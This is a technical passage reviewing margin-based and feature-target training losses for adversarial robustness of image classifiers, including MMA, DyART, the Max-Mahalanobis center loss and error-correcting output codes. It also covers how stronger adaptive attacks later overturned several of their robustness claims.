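Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 makes every logit margin, Lipschitz constant and gradient norm ten times as large, so the factor cancels in the guarantee. Scaling doesn't change any decision, so the decision boundary and the input margins stay the same. A larger logit margin is therefore evidence of robustness only if the gradients have not grown in proportion.

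The objection matters in practice because cross-entropy falls when a network scales up its logits on images it already classifies correctly. Kanai and colleagues report average logit margins on perturbed training images at the end of training, and these match robustness only loosely. On SVHN the average was 7.55 for AT, 7.59 for SOVR and 9.32 for EWAT, a method that gives more weight to images with uncertain outputs. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.6%, 48.5% and 47.6%, respectively. EWAT had the largest average margin, but SOVR was the most robust, and it beat AT by almost three points with nearly the same margin. On CIFAR-10, moving AT from PreActResNet-18 to the wider network nearly doubled the average margin, from 3.66 to 6.96, but raised robust accuracy only from 48.0% to 51.9%. The comparison is rough because the accuracies come from test images and from networks saved earlier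 in training.

Kanai and colleagues want logit margins to grow while the Lipschitz constants stay small. They measured gradient norms to check that SOVR does not merely scale up the logits.

The support vector machine is the classical solution to this problem for linear classifiers. If a two-class classifier computes $w \cdot x + b$, the Euclidean distance from $x$ to its boundary is $|w \cdot x + b| / \lVert w \rVert_2$, which does not change when $w$ and $b$ are multiplied by the same nonzero number. The support vector machine fixes the scale by requiring $|w \cdot x + b| \ge 1$ for every training point. Each point is then at least $1/\lVert w \rVert_2$ from the boundary, and training maximises this distance by minimising the slope $\lVert w \rVert_2$. Elsayed and colleagues show that their distance estimate reduces to this case when the network is linear. A deep network has no single slope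 to minimise, so losses that aim to increase the input margin have to control the slope in some other way.

### Building the Lipschitz constant into the loss

Lipschitz-margin training, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proposed in 2018, builds the guarantee into the training loss for perturbations of Euclidean length up to $c$. If $L$ is a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of logits, such a perturbation can change the difference between two logits by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Lc$. The method adds this amount to the logit of every wrong class before computing the loss, so training treats an image as correctly classified only if its logit margin exceeds this amount.

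This also removes most of the benefit of rescaling the logits, because multiplying them by 10 multiplies the added amount by 10 too. As the scale grows, the loss falls on images that already have the guarantee and eventually rises on the others.

$L$ is hard to bound tightly for a deep network. The bound usually comes from multiplying bounds for the layers, and the product can far exceed any slope near real images. Ding and colleagues argue that constraining the whole network often harms accuracy, while penalizing the slope only at the training images is too local to account for the regions around them. They concluded that such methods had not yet achieved strong robustness. Kanai and colleagues likewise judge certified defences of this kind, including Lipschitz-margin training, to be less robust in practice than AT. However, these methods provide a proof of robustness for each image that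 passes certification, which AT can't do.

One can also build a network in which every logit has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A logit margin of $m$ then guarantees that the boundary is at least $m/2$ away, so a guarantee at 8/255 requires a margin of only 0.063. A margin this small barely changes ordinary cross-entropy. With ten classes, the loss lies between 0.66 and 2.25, compared with 0.69 and 2.30 for a tie. Multiplying the logits by 100 only inside the loss lowers the range to between 0.002 and 0.017. The multiplier doesn't change a given network's decisions or guarantee, but it determines which images still produce a sizeable gradient, and so whose margins the next updates will change.

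### Estimating the distance from one gradient

Elsayed and colleagues avoid global constants and estimate the distance to the boundary from the slope at the image. Near $x$, the lead of the true class over class $k$ is approximately

$$z_y(x) - z_k(x) + a \cdot \delta, \qquad a = \nabla_x z_y(x) - \nabla_x z_k(x).$$

If no coordinate moves by more than $t$, the term $a \cdot \delta$ can't fall below $-t \lVert a \rVert_1$. It reaches that value when every coordinate moves by $t$ against the sign of its entry in $a$. The lead therefore disappears at the distance

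$$\tilde d_k(x) = \frac{z_y(x) - z_k(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x z_y(x) - \nabla_x z_k(x) \rVert_1}.$$

Like the difference of logits ratio, this fraction doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, but here the denominator is a slope and the result is a distance. The loss for an image is

$$\max_{k \ne y}\; \max\{0,\; \gamma - \tilde d_k(x)\},$$

where $\gamma$ is the distance that training should reach; a sum over the wrong classes can replace the outer maximum. If the true class leads by 1 and the denominator is 50, the estimated distance is 0.02, or about 5/255. With $\gamma = 8/255$, the image incurs a loss of about 0.011. Beyond $\gamma$ the loss is zero. For a misclassified image $\tilde d_k$ is negative, so the loss covers both the way back to the boundary and a further $\gamma$ on the right side.

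Differentiating this loss with respect to the weights would involve second derivatives. To save memory, Elsayed and colleagues treat the denominator as a constant during backpropagation and recompute it at the next forward pass. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they found that this made little difference to accuracy. However, with the denominator held constant, scaling up the logits again appears to reduce the loss. If an update increases all the logits by 10% and the denominator is fixed at 50, the estimated distance appears to grow from 0.02 to 0.022. At the next forward pass, the denominator is recomputed as 55 and the estimate returns to 0.02.

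The estimate also fails where the slope changes. For example, a logit margin of 1 might fall at a rate of 10 per unit of distance at the image, but at a rate of 100 once the perturbation exceeds 0.01. The estimated distance would be 0.1, but the boundary would be 0.019 away, within the usual budget.

Elsayed and colleagues applied the same loss to hidden layers by measuring distances between internal representations, which worked better than applying it to the input alone. They also added a small amount of cross-entropy. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy alone. On ImageNet, accuracy under the fast gradient sign method with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ rose from 33% to 44%. Their tests predate AutoAttack and used only this one-step attack and its iterative version, with adversarial examples from either the same network or another one.

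### Max-margin adversarial training

Ding and colleagues look for the boundary with an attack instead of estimating its position from one gradient. Their method, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), starts from the objective

$$\sum_{\text{correct}} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d(x)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{\text{wrong}} \mathrm{CE}(z(x), y).$$

The first sum covers the training images that the network currently classifies correctly and increases their input margins up to a threshold $d_{\max}$. The second applies cross-entropy to the misclassified images, with weight $\beta$.

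The obstacle is that $d(x)$ is itself the solution of a minimisation problem whose constraint depends on the weights, so Danskin's theorem does not apply. Ding and colleagues show that one can increase $d(x)$ without differentiating through the search. Let $\delta^*$ be the shortest successful perturbation, the smallest one that reaches the boundary. In one dimension, the condition $m(\delta^*(\theta), \theta) = 0$ holds for every value of a weight $\theta$, and differentiating it gives

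$$\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta} = -\,\frac{\partial m / \partial \theta}{\partial m / \partial \delta}.$$

If the boundary lies in the positive direction, $m$ falls as $\delta$ grows, so the denominator is negative. Any weight change that raises the logit margin at $\delta^*$ therefore moves the boundary outwards. Ding and colleagues prove a weaker version for networks and norms that are not differentiable everywhere, including the L-infinity norm.

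MMA makes a further change because the logit margin has an unstable gradient, which jumps whenever another class becomes the closest rival. The soft logit margin loss replaces the maximum with a smooth function:

$$\mathrm{SLM}(z, y) = \log \sum_{k \ne y} e^{z_k} - z_y, \qquad -m \;\le\; \mathrm{SLM} \;\le\; -m + \log(K-1).$$

For logits of 2 (the true class), 1 and −1, the soft loss is −0.87, compared with $-m = -1$. The soft loss is never below $-m$, so it reaches zero before the perturbation reaches the true boundary, and training uses a lower bound on the input margin. Cross-entropy equals $\log(1 + e^{\mathrm{SLM}})$, so the two losses have gradients in the same direction and MMA can use cross-entropy for the weight update. When the soft loss is zero, the true class has a probability of one half.

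In each training step, MMA runs PGD on every correctly classified image, using the perturbation length it last found for that image. It then searches by bisection along the direction of that perturbation for the point where the soft loss is zero. The network trains on this point only if it lies closer to the image than $d_{\max}$, so images with larger margins don't contribute to this part of the loss. When Ding and colleagues trained with this loss alone, the loss surface around the images became so flat that PGD worked poorly. They therefore gave cross-entropy on the clean images one third of the total weight.

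The same analysis shows a weakness in standard adversarial training (AT). If the fixed budget $\varepsilon$ is smaller than an image's input margin, AT raises a lower bound on that margin. If $\varepsilon$ is larger, AT lowers the loss at a point beyond the boundary, and the boundary may move closer to the image. To check this, Ding and colleagues followed 500 CIFAR-10 training images under Euclidean perturbations. At the end of training, 37.8% had input margins below 0.05 under AT with a fixed budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% under MMA. Under L-infinity perturbations, AT with a fixed budget of 24/255 failed, with accuracy near 10%. When the budget grew gradually from zero to 24/255, AT reached 58.4% clean accuracy, which also supports the analysis.

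The evaluation of MMA was thorough for its time. It combined PGD from ten random starts with adversarial examples from all the other networks in the comparison, for a total of 320 attacks per image. With $d_{\max} = 32/255$, MMA had 84.4% clean accuracy and 47.2% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 85.1% and 46.5% for AT at 8/255. MMA's advantage in robust accuracy was larger at 16/255, with 18.9% compared with 12.3% for AT. A gradient-free SPSA attack on 100 test images found no adversarial examples where PGD had failed.

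### MMA under AutoAttack

Kanai and colleagues trained MMA with the original code and the same threshold of 32/255. Compared with AT, it had higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy in every setting:

| Dataset and network | AT, clean (%) | AT, AutoAttack (%) | MMA, clean (%) | MMA, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 81.6 | 48.0 | 85.5 | 37.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 85.6 | 51.9 | 87.8 | 43.1 |
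| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 89.8 | 45.6 | 93.9 | 41.0 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 53.0 | 23.7 | 60.6 | 18.4 |

Weaker attacks hardly revealed the problem. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, MMA had 51.6% accuracy and AT 52.5% under 100 steps of PGD. The figures were 56.3% and 56.8% under SPSA, and 51.0% and 50.0% under PGD on the logit margin. AutoAttack lowered MMA's accuracy by another 14 points but AT's by only two.

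Kanai and colleagues also tested the networks at 12/255 and 16/255, where MMA might do better because its threshold of 32/255 is meant for larger perturbations than 8/255. Of the three datasets, MMA moved ahead only on SVHN, where it drew level at 12/255 and led at 16/255, with about 14% against 10.6%. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, it was still behind at 16/255, with 8.8% against 13.6%, and it also trailed on the wider network and on CIFAR-100.

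Kanai and colleagues attribute the failure to steep gradients, since MMA had the largest gradient norms of the methods they measured. Its logit margins were also small, averaging −0.56 on perturbed CIFAR-10 training images, compared with 3.66 for AT. A small logit margin combined with a steep slope means that the boundary is close, though a small margin alone would not matter in a method that aims to increase distance from the boundary.

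This explains why MMA is vulnerable but not why ordinary PGD missed so much of the vulnerability, since a steep slope should help any gradient attack. Part of the reason may be that MMA itself uses a PGD direction to locate the nearest boundary point. If PGD misses a closer point in another direction, training pushes back the wrong part of the boundary, and a later test with PGD is likely to miss the same point. AutoAttack's targeted attacks and its minimum-perturbation attack search more directions. Kanai and colleagues did not test this explanation.

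### Pushing back the closest parts of the boundary

Xu and colleagues criticise MMA for treating all images alike and for increasing the average distance only indirectly. They begin by asking how fast the boundary moves relative to each image during training. If $\hat x$ is the boundary point closest to an image and $\theta'$ is the current rate of change of the weights, the input margin grows at the speed

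$$s = \frac{\nabla_\theta m(\hat x) \cdot \theta'}{\lVert \nabla_x m(\hat x) \rVert_1}.$$

The numerator is the rate at which training raises the logit margin at $\hat x$. Dividing it by the slope gives the speed at which the boundary moves, so the same rise in margin moves the boundary further where the slope is smaller.

Xu and colleagues measured these speeds for a single AT update on CIFAR-10, starting from each of two partly trained networks, one with no robustness and one with 42% accuracy under PGD. Among the correctly classified images within 8/255 of the boundary, 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second had negative speeds, meaning that the boundary was moving towards them even though the update used them. Two updates are a small sample, but they illustrate what Ding and colleagues had predicted for images whose input margin is below the budget.

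Dynamics-aware robust training (DyART) is their remedy. It adds to cross-entropy a cost that depends directly on the input margin $R$ of each correctly classified image:

$$h(R) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{\alpha} e^{-\alpha R}, & R < r_0 \\ 0, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The cost falls as $R$ grows, and it falls fastest when $R$ is small. An update that lowers the total cost can still reduce some input margins, but gains on other images must outweigh those reductions. A reduction counts for more when the image is close to the boundary, and $\alpha$ determines how much more. *Does simple trump complex?* reuses the original settings, $\alpha = 3$ and $r_0 = 16/255$. If the method measures $R$ on the 0-to-1 scale of pixel intensities, an image on the boundary has only about 1.2 times the weight of one at the threshold $r_0$.

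DyART's more important difference from earlier losses may be its gradient, which is the full derivative of the input margin, $\nabla_\theta m(\hat x) / \lVert \nabla_x m(\hat x) \rVert_1$. MMA needs only the direction of the update for each image, so it leaves out the division by the slope and weights the images differently from the true average distance. Working at the boundary also removes the incentive to rescale the logits that remains in the loss of Elsayed and colleagues, because the logit margin at $\hat x$ is zero at any scale.

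Finding $\hat x$ takes a lot of computation. FAB, the minimum-perturbation attack that is also part of AutoAttack, finds it reliably but has to consider the boundary with every wrong class. DyART combines these boundaries into one soft boundary by replacing the largest wrong-class logit with $\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{k \ne y} e^{\beta z_k}$. MMA uses the same smoothing with $\beta = 1$. For ten classes, the smoothed value can exceed the largest wrong-class logit by up to 2.2 with $\beta = 1$, but by at most 0.44 with DyART's $\beta = 5$, so DyART's soft boundary lies closer to the true one.

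### Testing the components separately

DyART differs from the loss of Elsayed and colleagues in several ways. *Does simple trump complex?* adds these changes to the older loss in stages, using CIFAR-10 and VGG-16, a 16-layer network without residual connections. The experiments apply the older loss only at the input and only to the strongest rival class. They also leave out the weight averaging and the ten million synthetic images that helped the original DyART. In the table, "burn-in" is an initial period of ordinary training, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the margin term. The table shows the network from each method that did best under APGD with cross-entropy at a budget of 8/255.

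| Training loss | Clean (%) | APGD, cross-entropy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Elsayed's loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| with burn-in | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| with burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| with burn-in and exponential cost, λ = 1000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| with distances from FAB | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| with distances from FAB and soft boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
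| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

AutoAttack reduces the robustness of the network in the fifth row to almost nothing. In a paper that tested only with cross-entropy, the same network would look like a success, with 49% robustness and a loss of less than six points of clean accuracy. DyART scores lower under the cross-entropy attack but loses only 0.3 points when tested with the full AutoAttack ensemble. However, DyART's result depends on which of its networks is selected. The one with the highest clean accuracy, 84.89%, kept 18.77% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.01% under AutoAttack.

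The AutoAttack results do not support the study's conclusion that burn-in and the exponential cost greatly improve robustness. That conclusion rests on the results for APGD with cross-entropy, and both changes may simply have made that attack less effective. This could happen if a heavily weighted margin term with a frozen denominator inflates the logits until cross-entropy saturates, but the study did not measure logit scale.

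Its other conclusion, that an accurate gradient of the input margin matters more than an accurate estimate of the margin's size, fits the evidence better. Replacing the one-gradient estimate with FAB did not help, and only DyART, which has the full gradient, stayed robust under AutoAttack. But the study reached this conclusion by elimination. It did not test the older loss with only the full gradient added, so DyART's robustness could also come from a combination of components. DyART's 33% shows that training on the input margin can produce real robustness in VGG-16, but the study has no AT baseline on this network, so it doesn't show whether this method produces more robustness than ordinary adversarial training would.

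## Losses that prescribe where features should lie

Losses built on the input margin have to locate the decision boundary for every training image. It takes less computation to fix a target output for each class in advance, either a point in space or a string of bits, and train the network to produce it. This needs no attack during training, and it barely reduced clean accuracy in the original papers. The two best-known defences of this kind were claimed to be substantially robust, but stronger attacks removed nearly all of that robustness.

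### The feature-density argument

A network turns an image into a feature vector $f(x)$, the output of its last hidden layer, and computes the logits from it as $z_k = W_k \cdot f + b_k$. Cross-entropy influences the features only through these logits. In *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue that this contributes to networks' lack of robustness and that a loss should act on the features directly.

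Pang and colleagues start from a result by Schmidt and colleagues (2018), who showed that learning a robust classifier can take far more training samples than learning an ordinary one, and suspected that datasets such as CIFAR-10 are too small. Some researchers responded by adding unlabelled images. Pang and colleagues keep the dataset as it is and try to pack its features more densely, where density means the number of training features in a small region divided by its volume.

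Cross-entropy, they argue, does not produce dense features. Completing the square in the formula for the logits gives

$$z_k = -\lVert f - \tfrac{1}{2} W_k \rVert_2^2 + b_k + \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert W_k \rVert_2^2 + \lVert f \rVert_2^2.$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. Each class therefore has an implicit centre at $\tfrac{1}{2}W_k$, but the loss depends only on how the feature's distances to the centres compare, not on how close it is to its own. When one rival class dominates, all features with the same loss lie on an infinite flat surface. A feature can move anywhere along this surface without changing the loss, and moving off it, away from the rival class, always lowers the loss.

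Pang and colleagues prove a stronger statement for related losses that give each class its own scale. If the true class has the smaller scale, features with loss $C$ lie on a sphere whose squared radius grows like $|\log C|$, so the density tends to zero as training succeeds. This theorem does not cover ordinary cross-entropy, which uses the same scale for every class. For cross-entropy, they conclude only that training does not explicitly control the density. Their analysis also groups the training images by the pair of true class and closest rival. ImageNet has about 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, so each pair has fewer than two images on average.

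Their remedy is the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, half the squared distance to a preset centre $\mu_y$:

$$L_{\mathrm{MMC}}(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f(x) - \mu_y \rVert_2^2.$$

Features with loss $C$ lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{2C}$ around the centre of their class, and the sphere shrinks as the loss falls. In a $D$-dimensional feature space, their density is inversely proportional to $C^{(D-1)/2}$, other things being equal. The network predicts the class with the nearest centre.

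The older centre loss of Wen and colleagues (2016) uses the same formula but recomputes the centres from the features during training. On its own, it has a useless solution in which all features and centres shrink to zero. Wen and colleagues therefore combine it with cross-entropy, which keeps the classes apart, but training then has to balance the two losses. MMC doesn't need a second loss because its centres are fixed and can't collapse.

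The remaining step in the argument is that if each feature has many neighbours of its own class, there are locally enough samples to learn a robust classifier. Pang and colleagues offer this link between density and robustness as an intuition and support it with experiments, but their theorems cover only density.

### Placing the centres

All centres have the same length, which Pang and colleagues set to 10. They choose the directions so that the largest inner product between any two centres is as small as possible, which maximises the smallest angle between them. For three classes the solution follows from one line of algebra. The squared length of a sum of vectors can't be negative, so

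$$0 \le \lVert \mu_1 + \mu_2 + \mu_3 \rVert_2^2 = 300 + 2(\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2 + \mu_1 \cdot \mu_3 + \mu_2 \cdot \mu_3).$$

The three inner products add up to at least −150, so the largest is at least −50. Three centres 120° apart reach this limit. In two dimensions they can be (10, 0) for cat, (−5, 8.66) for dog and (−5, −8.66) for truck, and any two are 17.3 apart. The same reasoning for ten classes gives inner products of −100/9 and distances of 14.9.

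If a cat image has the features (9, 1), its loss is ½(1² + 1²) = 1, and gradient descent moves the features straight towards the cat centre, (10, 0). The dog and truck centres don't affect the update. With cross-entropy, the dog and truck probabilities would determine the update's size and direction.

### What the original experiments found

Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10. Because PGD on cross-entropy might be misleading here, they adapted their attacks to the new loss. The untargeted attack maximised the distance from the centre of the true class, and the targeted attack minimised the distance to the centre of a target class. The table gives accuracies in per cent after 50 steps of PGD. "Targeted AT" and "untargeted AT" refer to the type of PGD examples used in training, at a budget of 8/255.

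| Training | Clean | Targeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | ≤ 1 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Cross-entropy with centre loss | 92.8 | ≤ 1 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| MMC, random centres | 92.3 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| MMC | 92.7 | 26.6 | 24.8 | 17.5 |
| Targeted AT, cross-entropy | 83.7 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 16.0 |
| Targeted AT, MMC | 83.0 | 67.0 | 53.5 | 45.1 |
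| Untargeted AT, cross-entropy | 80.9 | 69.4 | 53.9 | 21.5 |
| Untargeted AT, MMC | 81.8 | 70.1 | 55.0 | 27.7 |

Without adversarial training, MMC still classified about a quarter of the images correctly under attack, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Random centres of the same length did somewhat worse than the optimal ones but far better than cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues take this as evidence that density itself helps. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under ten steps of untargeted PGD rose from 8.0% to 23.4%.

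Combining MMC with adversarial training (AT) looked even better. After targeted AT at 8/255, doubling the attack's perturbation limit reduced the cross-entropy network's accuracy by 32 points and the MMC network's by only 8. Such a small drop should have raised doubts, because it often means that the attack is failing. With untargeted AT, the advantage of MMC shrank to 1.1 points at 8/255 and 6.2 points at 16/255.

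To rule out gradient masking, Pang and colleagues also ran the gradient-free SPSA attack. As they raised the number of samples per gradient estimate from 128 to 8,192, accuracy under the untargeted attack fell from 57% to 37%, close to the 36.0% under ten steps of PGD. They concluded that the robustness was real, but the agreement shows only that PGD had usable gradients for the loss it used. If an attack's loss is poorly chosen, the attack can be weak even when it doesn't rely on gradients.

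### How the MMC defence failed

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen published defences and circumvented all of them. They chose MMC to represent defences that replace cross-entropy, and they began by looking at the logits. For a network with centres, the logits are the negative distances to the centres. The largest tended to be near 0 and the others near −200. (Their printed formula leaves out the square, but the number fits squared distances: two of the ten centres are 14.9 apart, and 14.9² is about 222.)

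With such logits, cross-entropy is almost useless as an attack objective. In the three-class example, the features (9, 1) have squared distances of 2, 255 and 289 to the centres of cat, dog and truck. The softmax gives the two wrong classes a combined probability of about $10^{-110}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the gradient vanishes too. Tramèr and colleagues divided the logits by a large constant, and accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 24% to 18%. They found it worrying that this helped the attack at all, since it doesn't change any of the model's decisions.

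Rescaling did not break the defence completely, possibly because the centres are symmetric. Once the logits are small, cross-entropy gives all nine other classes similar weights, and their combined effect is to push the features directly away from the true centre. In that direction the decision boundary is 10 units away, at the origin, compared with 7.5 units in the direction of a single other class.

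The attack that worked uses the same quantity as the network's own decision rule. For each wrong class $t$, it minimises

$$\lVert f(x + \delta) - \mu_t \rVert_2^2$$

and counts the image as broken if any of the attempts succeeds. This left less than 0.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031.

The original evaluation's targeted attack already minimised the squared distance to a target centre, so Tramèr and colleagues are not quite fair in describing that evaluation as lacking adaptive attacks. Their own attack seems to differ mainly in trying every wrong class instead of relying on one target label. The original untargeted attack had a worse flaw, because an attack that maximises the MMC loss can use its whole budget moving features away from their own centre without bringing them closer to another. In the example, the point (30, 0) has a loss of 200 and is still classified as a cat, while the point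 halfway between the cat and dog centres, where the prediction is about to change, has a loss of only 37.5.

The argument for MMC fails at the step from density to robustness, because density in feature space does not bound distance in input space. MMC does gather features around their centres, and nothing in the re-evaluation contradicts that. To change the prediction of an image whose features sit exactly on their centre, an attacker has to move the features by 7.5 units. With a perturbation of 8/255, the features must move at an average rate of about 240 units per unit of pixel change. The loss does not keep the rate below that, because it depends only on the features of unperturbed training images. The same gap separates the logit margin from the input margin. Density also depends on the scale of the features, because halving all features and centres would multiply it by $2^D$ without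 changing any decision.

The result by Schmidt and colleagues concerns the number of independent samples a classifier learns from. Moving the features of 50,000 images closer together does not add independent samples, so the result does not support the step either.

Near-zero accuracy is normal for networks that have never trained on adversarial examples. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack reduces nearly all such models to below 10%. Tramèr and colleagues give no result for MMC combined with adversarial training, so their attack does not settle whether the smaller gains in the lower half of the table are real. They do warn about such combinations in general. Many of the defences they studied were less robust when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak for the modified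 network.

### Error-correcting output codes

The other defence also gives each class a fixed target, in this case a codeword, which is a string of bits. Dietterich and Bakiri introduced error-correcting output codes in the 1990s as a way to build a classifier for many classes out of binary ones. Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, used them to defend against adversarial examples.

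A code matrix has one row per class and one column per binary classifier. This one covers four classes with seven bits:

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| Dog | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Truck | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Ship | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |

Each column is a yes-or-no task. For example, classifier 3 separates the animals from the vehicles, and classifier 7 separates cats from everything else. To classify an image, the network picks the row that differs from its seven answers in the fewest places. The number of differing places is called the Hamming distance.

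Any two rows of the matrix are at a Hamming distance of 4. Suppose classifier 3 gets a cat image wrong and the others are right, so that the answers are + + − + + + +. They differ from the cat row in one place, from the truck and ship rows in three and from the dog row in five, so the prediction is still "cat". If classifier 7 is also wrong, cat, truck and ship tie at a distance of 2. A code with minimum distance $h$ corrects $\lfloor (h-1)/2 \rfloor$ wrong bits, which is one bit here. Ordinary one-hot labels, whose code matrix is the identity, have a minimum distance of 2 and correct none.

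Verma and Swami replace the count of differing bits with a smooth version, so that the network can output probabilities. If $z$ now stands for the raw outputs of the $N$ binary classifiers and $c_k$ for the codeword of class $k$, written with entries of 1 and −1, then

$$p_k = \frac{\max(0,\; c_k \cdot \tanh(z))}{\sum_j \max(0,\; c_j \cdot \tanh(z))}.$$

Tanh squashes each output into the range from −1 to 1. In the example, where one output is confidently wrong, the dot products are 5 for cat, −3 for dog and 1 each for truck and ship. Cat gets a probability of 5/7, or 0.71, whereas a perfect match would get 1, so the probability falls gradually as more bits are wrong. Verma and Swami object that softmax gives high confidence almost everywhere in logit space, except in a thin layer where two logits are nearly equal.

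Verma and Swami argue that their method improves robustness because an attacker has to change several outputs at once. They use Hadamard codes, whose codewords differ in half their bits, so a 16-bit code has a distance of 8 and tolerates three wrong bits. They also split the bits among four separate networks to make simultaneous errors less likely. A larger required change in the outputs means a larger change in the image only if the outputs are no more sensitive to the pixels than before. Verma and Swami explicitly assume that the norm of the outputs' derivatives is about the same for all codes, because they observed this on several datasets. Their loss does not enforce it, so the argument has the same weakness as the one for MMC.

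On CIFAR-10, the 32-bit version had 89.1% clean accuracy and 57.4% accuracy under PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.031, compared with 87.1% and 47.0% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The gap was wider under the attack of Carlini and Wagner, where the 32-bit version had 78% accuracy and the adversarially trained network had 8%. Verma and Swami argued that gradient masking did not explain their results, because accuracy dropped towards zero as the perturbation budget grew.

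### Two re-evaluations of the codes

Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same curve, which still showed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. An attack that leaves accuracy near 40% must therefore be faulty.

They found the cause in the code. The implementation squashed the outputs with tanh, took a logarithm and then applied a softmax, and the cross-entropy attack took another logarithm. Each of these operations can lose the gradient to rounding. For example, if a raw output is 10, tanh rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and its computed gradient is zero, so the attack gets no gradient from that classifier.

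Tramèr and colleagues removed the squashing function and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. Accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, ran each attack from five random starts, and counted it as successful if any of its 100 steps fooled the model. Accuracy fell below 5%.

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020; not the Zhang and colleagues who designed TRADES) reached a similar conclusion in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, but with a harder task for the attacker, which had to produce one particular wrong class, chosen at random. Their attack works on the raw outputs and ignores the decoder. At each step it pushes the bit that agrees least with the target codeword, until all bits agree. The researchers trained their own networks,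 with a separate branch for every bit, and attacked 300 images per dataset.

The attack succeeded on 98.6% of the CIFAR-10 images, 72.3% of the MNIST images, and 93.3% of the images from GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The GTSRB network had 32 classes and 32-bit codewords. A version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that works on the decoded scores succeeded on only 42.3% of the images for that network, so longer codes had hindered this less suitable attack far more than the first one.

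These rates are not comparable to robust accuracy at 8/255, because the attack searches for a small perturbation with no fixed limit. Its signal-to-noise ratios correspond to a typical change of about 3 intensity levels out of 256 on CIFAR-10 and about 20 on MNIST, so the CIFAR-10 result is a real failure of the defence, while the MNIST result is weaker evidence of one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea that adversarial examples can be detected by their low confidence. They required a wider margin on every bit, which raised the average probability of the wrong class on CIFAR-10 from 0.546 to 0.993, above the 0.908 that clean images got for their true class. The typical change to an image grew only from about 3 to 4 intensity levels.

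### Later codes

Later researchers tried to make the binary classifiers fail independently. Song, Kang and Tay (2021), in *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks*, point out that two different columns of a code can define the same task. For example, the columns 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1 both separate the first class from the other two, so a perturbation that fools one classifier will probably fool the other. They search for a code with well-separated rows and columns, train all 30 classifiers jointly and add a term that encourages diversity.

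On CIFAR-10 they report 85.1% clean accuracy and 71.6% under PGD at 0.04. They followed two of the warnings of Tramèr and colleagues, leaving out the unstable logarithm and replacing cross-entropy in the attack, but judging by their own results, the attack was still weak. It left the 16-bit network of Verma and Swami at 63.1%, although the earlier attack had brought a network of the same family below 5% at a smaller budget. In a separate experiment with 200 steps of PGD at 0.03, their defence kept only 59.6%. Robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so 71.6% at 0.04 is an overestimate. Their best result, 69.4% for the code combined with adversarial training, against 51.9% for adversarial training alone, may also be too high for the same reason.

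In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) blame the earlier failures on shared layers, which let one perturbation fool several classifiers. They give every bit its own network and train each with a hinge loss, which is zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Their evaluation is the most careful in this line of work. It uses 200 steps of PGD with either cross-entropy or the margin loss, with and without tanh, and counts an attack as successful if it fools the model at any step. With 16 bits and a perturbation size of 0.031, the strongest of these attacks left 1.4% accuracy when four classifiers shared their early layers, 7.1% when two did and 26.4% when none did. The accuracy of ordinary ensembles of 6 or 16 networks fell to zero.

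So independence does help, but it requires one full network per bit. However, all the attacks were untargeted, and MMC had also classified about a quarter of the images correctly until someone ran attacks targeting every class. Philippon and Gagné also propose a different form of adversarial training for codes. With 16 bits, a perturbation can fool the whole ensemble by fooling just four classifiers, so the other twelve may learn little from it. They therefore generate a separate perturbation for each classifier, and report that this improves robustness further.

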